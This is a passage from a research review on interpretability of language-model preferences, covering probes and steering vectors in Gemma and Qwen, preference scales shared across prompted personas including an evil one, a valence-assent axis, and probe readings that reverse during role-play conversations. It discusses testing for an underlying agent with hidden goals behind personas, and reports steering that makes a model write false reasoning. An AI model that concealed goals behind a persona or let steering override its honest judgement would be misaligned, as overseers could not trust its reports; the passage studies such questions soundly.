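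An earlier report from the project, *Models have linear representations of what tasks they like*, found a much weaker effect, a shift of about 17 percentage points on tasks where Gemma's choices were already mixed. The report used a vector from layer 31, which is after the range where steering works best.

The earlier report also trained a probe on the activations of Gemma's base model to predict the post-trained model's preferences. On unfamiliar topics, its predictions correlated with those preferences at 0.63, compared with 0.82 using the post-trained model's own activations and 0.35 using a text encoder. One explanation is that pretraining teaches a general way to represent what the current character values. Another is that the base model represents facts that correlate with being liked, just as an animal might represent that an action leads to food without wanting any. The result doesn't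 distinguish between these explanations, because the preferences came from a different version of the model.

### One scale, opposite preferences

Gilg and colleagues then tested whether the Assistant's preference vector applies to other characters. They wrote prompts for six personas, including a mathematician, a slacker and an evil character who enjoys cruelty. The probe's readings had a correlation of 0.24 with the evil persona's preferences, even though that persona's utilities had a correlation of −0.15 with the Assistant's. A probe that tracked only the Assistant's preferences should have failed to predict the evil persona's.

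A correlation of 0.24 accounts for about 6% of the variation, and the correlation in the earlier report was −0.16 for the same character with a slightly different set-up. The pattern across all seven characters is more convincing. The researchers trained a probe on each character, including the Assistant, and tested it on the other six. In all 42 combinations, the probe predicted the new character's preferences better than the similarity between the two characters' utilities would suggest.

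The probe's readings also changed with the persona when Gemma had already written part of an answer. On the probe's scale, answers to harmless requests scored 4.52 points higher than answers to harmful ones under the Assistant, but 1.15 points lower under the evil persona. The comparison probe on the text encoder showed no such reversal. The reversal appeared only in Gemma and only at that point in the conversation. In Qwen, and at the end of the user's request in both models, the gap shrank without changing sign.

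These results make it necessary to separate two claims that are easy to run together. One is that a model uses a shared scale, so that the same internal direction represents "good" for every character. The other is that it has a stable ranking, so that the same things are good whichever character it is playing. Some invented readings show how the first can be true without the second:

| Task | Reading as the Assistant | Reading as the evil persona |
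|---|---|---|
| Plan a birthday party | 2 | −1 |
| Explain photosynthesis | 1 | −2 |
| Write a threatening letter | −3 | 1.5 |

In both columns, the character chooses the task with the highest reading, but the Assistant plans the party and the evil persona writes the threat. Conversely, two characters could both prefer the party while the network represented their preferences along unrelated directions. A probe trained on one character would then fail on the other.

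Steering experiments support the idea that Gemma's prompted personas share a preference scale. Steering with the Assistant's vector moved the chance of choosing a task, averaged across the six personas, from about 5% to 95%. It could even make the evil persona choose helpful tasks, which is hard to explain if the vector only made Gemma follow its persona prompt more closely. In open-ended conversation, the same steering made the evil persona more evil, but the Assistant's evil score stayed at the bottom of its range. The vector seems to represent something like "good by the current character's standards".

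### How far the shared scale extends

Gilg and colleagues could not reproduce the steering result on Qwen 3.5 122B, even though the probe was more accurate there. In a pilot with ten pairs of tasks, the largest change in choices was 0.06, compared with 0.94 on Gemma. Steering up to 40 times more strongly did not help. Qwen sends each token through only some of its parts, which may make it harder to steer with a single direction. It is also larger, and the researchers suggest that Gemma may share a scale between characters partly because it has less room to keep them separate.

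The shared scale may also depend on how a model acquires its character. When the researchers fine-tuned a copy of Qwen into a sadist instead of just prompting it, probes failed to transfer between the Assistant and the sadist. The Assistant's probe had a correlation of −0.10 with the sadist's preferences, and the sadist's probe had a correlation of 0.05 with the Assistant's preferences. In a small Llama model, however, probes did transfer to characters that other researchers had created by fine-tuning. The failure on Qwen could therefore come from the model, the character or the training.

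Other directions besides the preference vector also carry this information. When the researchers removed the vector from Gemma's activations and trained a new probe on what was left, the new probe predicted preferences almost as well on familiar kinds of task, but much worse on unfamiliar topics. A second direction, at right angles to the first, predicted the preferences of different personas nearly as well as the original.

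Although the vector can strongly influence Gemma's choices, Gemma doesn't need it to choose. Removing it while the model was choosing changed only 1% to 2% of choices, while removing a random direction, oddly, changed 4% to 25%. The researchers' simplest explanation is that the choice depends on many directions, so Gemma can choose without this one, but removing a random direction may disturb several that it needs.

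Gilg and colleagues also tested whether the same underlying preferences persist across personas. If an Assistant-like agent were playing every persona, a probe trained on one persona and tested on another should make errors that lean towards the Assistant's preferences. The errors leaned mostly towards the preferences of the persona the probe was trained on. After accounting for this, the researchers found that the errors resembled the mathematician's preferences slightly more than the Assistant's. This is evidence against an underlying agent that resembles the Assistant. It is weaker evidence against an agent with unfamiliar goals, and the test could not detect an agent whose own preferences never affected how it played a persona.

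### An axis for good and true

In *A Unified Representation Underlying the Judgment of Large Language Models*, Lu, Song and Wang (2025) make a broader claim about a shared scale, which they compare to the common currency in brains. They asked Qwen 2.5 14B whether it supported statements such as "Abortion should be a legal option," then used principal component analysis to find the directions along which its activations varied most. The first direction in layer 28 accounted for 26% of the variation and correlated at 0.89 with the model's support for a statement.

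Steering along this direction also changed whether the model classified news headlines as positive or negative. It made the model favour the more positive word in pairs like "correct" and "incorrect", but had no significant effect on pairs like "apple" and "banana". The direction distinguished true from false statements about alphabetical order too. Lu and colleagues therefore call it the valence-assent axis, where "valence" refers to what is good and "assent" to what the model agrees with. They found similar axes in all eight models they tested.

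The axis affected the model's reasoning as well as its answers. When the researchers pushed the model to agree that "ice" comes before "house" in the alphabet, it wrote that "i" comes before "h" and concluded that "ice" comes first.

An axis for agreement is not a scale of worth, though. A person can agree that a disaster happened without being glad of it, and most people place no value on the fact that "a" comes before "b". Lu and colleagues measured opinions and judgements, not what the model would give up to get something. In smaller models, the axis matched the model's own answers more closely than it matched the truth, which also suggests that it tracks endorsement. Jiang and colleagues' value axis, which tracks confidence in the current approach, may be related.

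Some of the evidence that good and true share an axis is also weaker than it looks. The reported correlation between positions on this axis and positions on an axis built from the alphabet statements is 0.995. But if true and false statements form two tight, well-separated clusters, any two directions that separate them will give a correlation close to 1, even if the directions differ considerably. The steering results are better evidence, because steering along an axis built only from opinions changed judgements about facts.

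Gilg and colleagues' preference vector also separated true statements from false ones, so the two studies may have found overlapping signals. Neither result shows that a model always ranks the same things highest. Lu and colleagues tested only post-trained models, but they suggest that the axis begins in pretraining, where people's writing links truth, approval and agreement.

### When readings reverse during a conversation

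A model's character can also change gradually during a conversation. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) trained probes on Gemma 3 27B to separate true answers from false ones and ethical answers from unethical ones. They then told the model it was "opposite day" and showed it a few reversed answers. Both probes' classifications reversed, so they labeled false answers true and unethical answers ethical.

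The first of these probes may have learned which answer the model was supposed to give rather than which answer was true, so the researchers trained a new one that also worked on opposite day. They tested it during one conversation in which an AI came to describe itself as conscious and another in which it claimed to be a god. The readings for basic science questions stayed roughly the same, but those for questions about the conversation's topic reversed. When two AIs in a script argued about whether they were conscious, the readings switched back and forth depending on which one was speaking.

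Lampinen and colleagues interpret this as role-play rather than a change in beliefs, partly because the effect was similar when Gemma merely read a script written by another model. Openly fictional stories had much less effect, and the smallest Gemma model they tested hardly changed. They tested only a few conversations and did not test the preferences that Gilg and colleagues measured.

A preference probe's readings could change for the same two reasons. Some items may have moved along a scale that still means the same thing, as the answers about consciousness appear to have done while the answers to science questions stayed where they were. Or the scale itself may have reversed, as it did for the first probes on opposite day. Lampinen and colleagues also found that steering along one direction could have opposite effects at different points in a conversation, as would happen if the scale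 reversed. A researcher could check for a reversal by including some tasks whose appeal should not change and repeating the steering test later in the conversation.

### Hunger and personas

Animals don't have stable rankings either. A hungry monkey may prefer a banana to a drink, then choose the drink after a meal. The brain seems to keep the same scale and move the reward along it, judging by Pastor-Bernier and colleagues' recordings from monkeys that had partly tired of a drink. The shared scale in Gemma resembles the one in monkeys in this respect.

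A monkey's preferences change for different reasons than a pretrained model's. Suppose a banana is worth 1 to a monkey when it is well fed and 5 when it is hungry, while a drink is worth 2 in both cases. The monkey's ranking changes, but a single rule covers both cases, that food is worth more to a hungry animal. Experimenters can also control hunger directly. It is therefore reasonable to treat the monkey as having one set of preferences that depend on its condition.

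A language model's preferences can change with anything in its prompt, as a monkey's change with hunger, and a prompt can turn a helpful character into a cruel one. A single function could still give the value of every task in every context, but it might be no more than a list of characters and their preferences. To show that a model has one set of preferences in the way a monkey does, researchers would need to find a few internal variables that predict how its values shift between characters, including characters not used to find the variables. Gilg and colleagues' results give some reason to look for such variables. With the number of training tasks held at 2,000, probes trained on four personas predicted a new persona's preferences better than probes trained on one, with an average correlation of 0.71 rather than 0.49.
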